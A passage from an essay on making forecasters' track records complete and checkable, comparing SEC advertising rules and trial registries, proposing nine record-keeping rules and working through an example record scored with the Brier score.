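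### Advertising past results

In the United States, investment advisers also face a rule on advertising. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) first adopted one in 1961 and replaced it in 2020. According to the SEC's *Supporting Statement Rule 206(4)-1*, there were 15,555 advisers as of September 2023.

A rule published in the Federal Register (2021) prohibits investment advisers from choosing results or time periods in a way that is not "fair and balanced". An adviser who advertises a portfolio's returns must show them over one, five and ten years with equal prominence, or over the portfolio's whole life if it is younger. Private funds are exempt from that requirement. Advisers who show results from similar portfolios may leave some out only if doing so doesn't make the results materially better.

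The rule also requires an adviser who shows the returns of a few investments to provide or offer the results of the whole portfolio. Backtests count as "hypothetical performance", which advisers can advertise only if they explain their assumptions and have policies to make sure it is relevant to the audience. Advisers must also keep copies of their advertisements and the records that support any returns they show.

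In September 2023 the SEC (2023) announced that nine advisers would pay a total of $850,000 for advertising hypothetical results to the public on their websites without the required policies. Two of them had also failed to keep copies of the advertisements. Mondaq's *Hypothetical Performance Crackdown* explains that one had changed the web page before saving a copy, and the other had not made sure that an outside company was archiving its pages. A forecaster whose only record is a personal website could easily lose that record in the same ways.

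These cases show that the SEC enforces the rule, but not whether advertisements have become less misleading. Compliance problems continue. Mayer Brown's *SEC Exam Staff’s Latest Risk Alert Regarding Compliance with the Advisers Act* (2025) describes the third such alert from the SEC's examiners since 2023, which covers testimonials and endorsements.

### Where forecasting differs

A forecasting record can be complete only within a declared scope, because no rule can prove that a person had no other opinions. Auditors can check a firm's list of clinical trials or investment accounts against outside evidence. A trial needs patients, doctors and money, so many people know it exists, and an account has a client who receives statements. A forecast may leave no such evidence, since it can take ten seconds and exist only in someone's head.

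Forecasters should revise their probabilities, but the question, the resolution criteria and the scoring rule should stay fixed, as a clinical trial's primary outcome normally should.

The other fields also have gatekeepers. Trial registration became normal after journals required it for publication, and the SEC can fine an adviser who breaks its rules. But no authority stops a television channel from inviting a pundit who keeps no record. Even the SEC's rule exempts unscripted live speech, which is how pundits make many of their predictions.

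The comparison with investment firms works best for companies that sell AI forecasts. These companies also have many strategies and customers, and a motive to retire failures quietly. But new systems cost them so little that a rule covering only products with paying customers would miss most of the selection, which happens before a system has any.

### Nine rules for forecasters

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Cost | How someone could get round it |
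|---|---|---|---|
| Declare the scope in advance | Skipping hard questions, or publishing only hits | Having to answer awkward questions | Declare a scope full of easy questions |
| Use one identity | Making opposite forecasts under different names | Less anonymity | Use a friend's name or a second company |
| Number every entry | Deleting forecasts or never opening sealed ones | Almost nothing | Start a second numbered series |
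| Keep every version, with its date | Overwriting an early mistake | Old errors stay visible | Delay recording a forecast until more news arrives |
| Fix the resolution criteria and scoring rule first | Reinterpreting a failed forecast, or choosing the kindest score | Time spent on drafting | Write criteria with room for judgment |
| Have someone independent keep the record | Quiet changes by the forecaster | Fees, or dependence on a website | Choose a custodian who needs the forecaster's business |
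| Publish regular snapshots | Later changes by the custodian, deliberate or accidental | A little storage | Make changes between snapshots |
| Log corrections without erasing the original | Passing off a rewritten forecast as a repair | A more cluttered record | Call a change of mind a typing error |
| Count the systems tried | Showing only the luckiest system | Revealing research effort | Leave out "tests" and "prototypes" |

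The rules complement each other. If entry 12 is deleted, the numbering reveals the gap, and a snapshot may show what the entry contained. Neither reveals a second account, so finding one requires an identity check. Hashes and append-only logs can make the numbering and snapshots hard to fake, but a public website that is regularly copied to a web archive is enough for most people.

A record's scope should describe a set of questions that someone else could compile, such as "all the AI questions on Metaculus that close in 2027". "Important developments in AI" is too vague, because the forecaster can decide afterwards what was important. If a forecaster drops a question, its entry should stay in the list, as a closed account stays in an investment firm's composite.

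Corrections need their own rule because custodians make mistakes too. Goldacre and colleagues published their working sheets for every trial and openly acknowledged two errors that readers helped them find among the 756 discrepancies they had identified. Thomson, by contrast, changed the old entries in its database of stock recommendations.

If readers know how many systems were tested, they can estimate roughly how much of the best one's score is luck. Suppose a company tests equally good systems on the same questions, and luck shifts each one's average Brier score by about 0.01 in either direction. The best of ten will look about 0.015 better than it really is, and the best of 100 about 0.025 better. If the company tested 100 but reports only ten, readers who adjust for ten will still remove more than half of the luck. Luck inflates the best score less if the systems are similar, since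 they will be lucky on the same questions.

### A complete record

The record below is an example with an invented forecaster, benchmark and result. Several of its conventions come from Good Judgment Open. The site dates an event by when it happened rather than when the media reported it, uses the first published data even if the source later revises it, and doesn't round figures. It makes an exception for obvious errors, such as a United Nations publication that overstated a figure for Pakistan by a factor of a thousand.

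| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecaster | Nadia Holm, who uses no other forecasting account. The custodian has checked her identity |
| Scope | All 40 questions on a list published on 1 January 2026 |
| Entry number | 17 of 40 |
| Question | Will an AI system score at least 80% on Benchmark X by 30 June 2026? |
| Resolution criteria | Yes if the official leaderboard shows a score of 80.0% or more dated from 1 January to 30 June 2026 (UTC). The first published figure counts unless it is an obvious error, and 79.96% is not enough. If the leaderboard closes before any system reaches 80%, the question is void |
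| Scoring rule | The Brier score of the forecast standing at the end of each day, averaged over all 181 scheduled days. Days without a forecast score 0.25. Days from the event onwards score 0 |
| Version 1 | 11 January: 40%. The best score is 61% and rising by about three points a month |
| Version 2 | 1 March: 30%. A major new model scored only 63% |
| Correction | 1 March: Holm first typed 3% and changed it to 30% four minutes later. Both entries remain visible |
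| Version 3 | 1 May: 80%. Another new model scored 76% |
| Resolution | Yes. On 3 June the leaderboard published a score of 81.4%, dated 1 June. The custodian settled the question on 4 June and saved a copy of the page |
| Snapshots | The custodian publishes the full list on the first of every month, and a public web archive saves it |
| Systems tried | None. These are one person's judgments |
| Final score | 0.283 |

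Anyone can check the final score from the dates and probabilities.

| Period | Days | Forecast | Daily Brier score | Days × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 January | 10 | None | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 11 January–28 February | 49 | 40% | 0.36 | 17.64 |
| 1 March–30 April | 61 | 30% | 0.49 | 29.89 |
| 1–31 May | 31 | 80% | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| 1–30 June | 30 | Already settled | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 181 | | | 51.27 |

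Holm's score is 51.27 divided by 181, or 0.283. Someone who said 50% from the first day would have scored 0.209, so Holm did worse on this question. If she could have erased the 30% forecast, leaving 40% in place until May, her score would have been 0.239. If the record had kept only her last forecast, her score would have been 0.04.

The record also prevents some disputes. Holm can't get credit for changing her forecast to 99% on 2 June, after the event but before the announcement. If a critic mocks her for saying 3%, the log shows that this was a typing error that lasted four minutes and never counted towards the score.

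### Objections to keeping records

Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, partly because they had to search long articles for outcomes described in different words. Forecasts are much quicker to check, since a program can recalculate a thousand scores in a second. Most of the work is writing good questions. At 20 minutes each, 50 questions a year would take about 17 hours, which is a lot for a hobby but little for a professional forecaster. Using questions that a forecasting site has already written avoids most of this work.

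**Privacy.** Some forecasters could lose their jobs for publishing what they think about their employer's industry. A custodian can check who they are and publish their record under a pseudonym. Forecasting companies can't always reveal their clients' questions, but they could publish summaries like GIPS reports and let an auditor see the details. GIPS reports give the number of accounts in a composite, the average return and how much the accounts' returns differed, without showing any client's holdings.

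Strict rules will put off some forecasters, who may not be the worst ones. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get experts to take part in his study. A busy scientist with useful opinions might say nothing rather than keep a numbered list of predictions. The rules should therefore apply to people who use their record to gain money or influence. Anyone should be free to guess publicly without keeping a record, as long as they don't later advertise the guesses that came true.

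**Safe and trivial forecasts.** If a record is permanent, the easiest way to protect it is to forecast only near-certainties. Fifty forecasts of 99% on events that were bound to happen give a Brier score of 0.0001. Peer scores and questions chosen by someone else reduce this advantage, but neither makes people forecast boldly. So readers who want probabilities for unlikely but important events should ask for them directly.

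The most serious objection is that nobody may check the records, and evidence from medicine supports it. An unchecked registry could even do harm if readers take an entry in it as a mark of quality. The remedy is to make checking easy and do some of it at random. An auditor could pick 20 entries a year, confirm how each question resolved, and search for public forecasts that the person didn't record. The search is the most important step, because a program can't detect a forecast that was never entered. Clients and journalists could provide much of the pressure by asking to see the whole record before they pay for or quote a forecast.

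### Which rules come first

A casual forecaster can keep a trustworthy record by using one account on a public forecasting site, which provides a custodian, dated versions, and fixed criteria and scoring. The only other thing they need to do is give the full record whenever they boast about a hit, for example by saying "I gave this 80%, and here are my other 63 forecasts."

For a paid expert, the most important rules are a declared scope, fixed resolution criteria and an independent custodian. Experts choose their own subjects and wording, so they have far more room for selection than users of a forecasting site. A newspaper could keep its columnists' records by publishing a list of 20 questions each January and printing the answers and scores the following year. Every version of a forecast should stay in the record, because a columnist may write about the same question ten times. Numbering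 the predictions matters less if the list is short and public.

A company selling forecasts should follow all nine rules, because it has the strongest motive to choose which forecasts to publicize and the most ways to do so. Reporting how many systems it tried matters most, followed by using an independent custodian and listing every product and account, including closed ones. The company should also report live forecasts separately from backtests, as firms that follow the GIPS standards do with real and theoretical returns, and record the exact version of the system behind each forecast.

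A forecasting company that wants to advertise one impressive prediction could follow the approach in the SEC's *Marketing Compliance* (2026). The SEC's staff allow advisers to show the before-fee returns on part of a portfolio, without the usual after-fee figure, if they show the whole portfolio's returns both before and after fees at least as prominently. The company could likewise print its total number of forecasts and overall score next to the prediction, in type at least as large.
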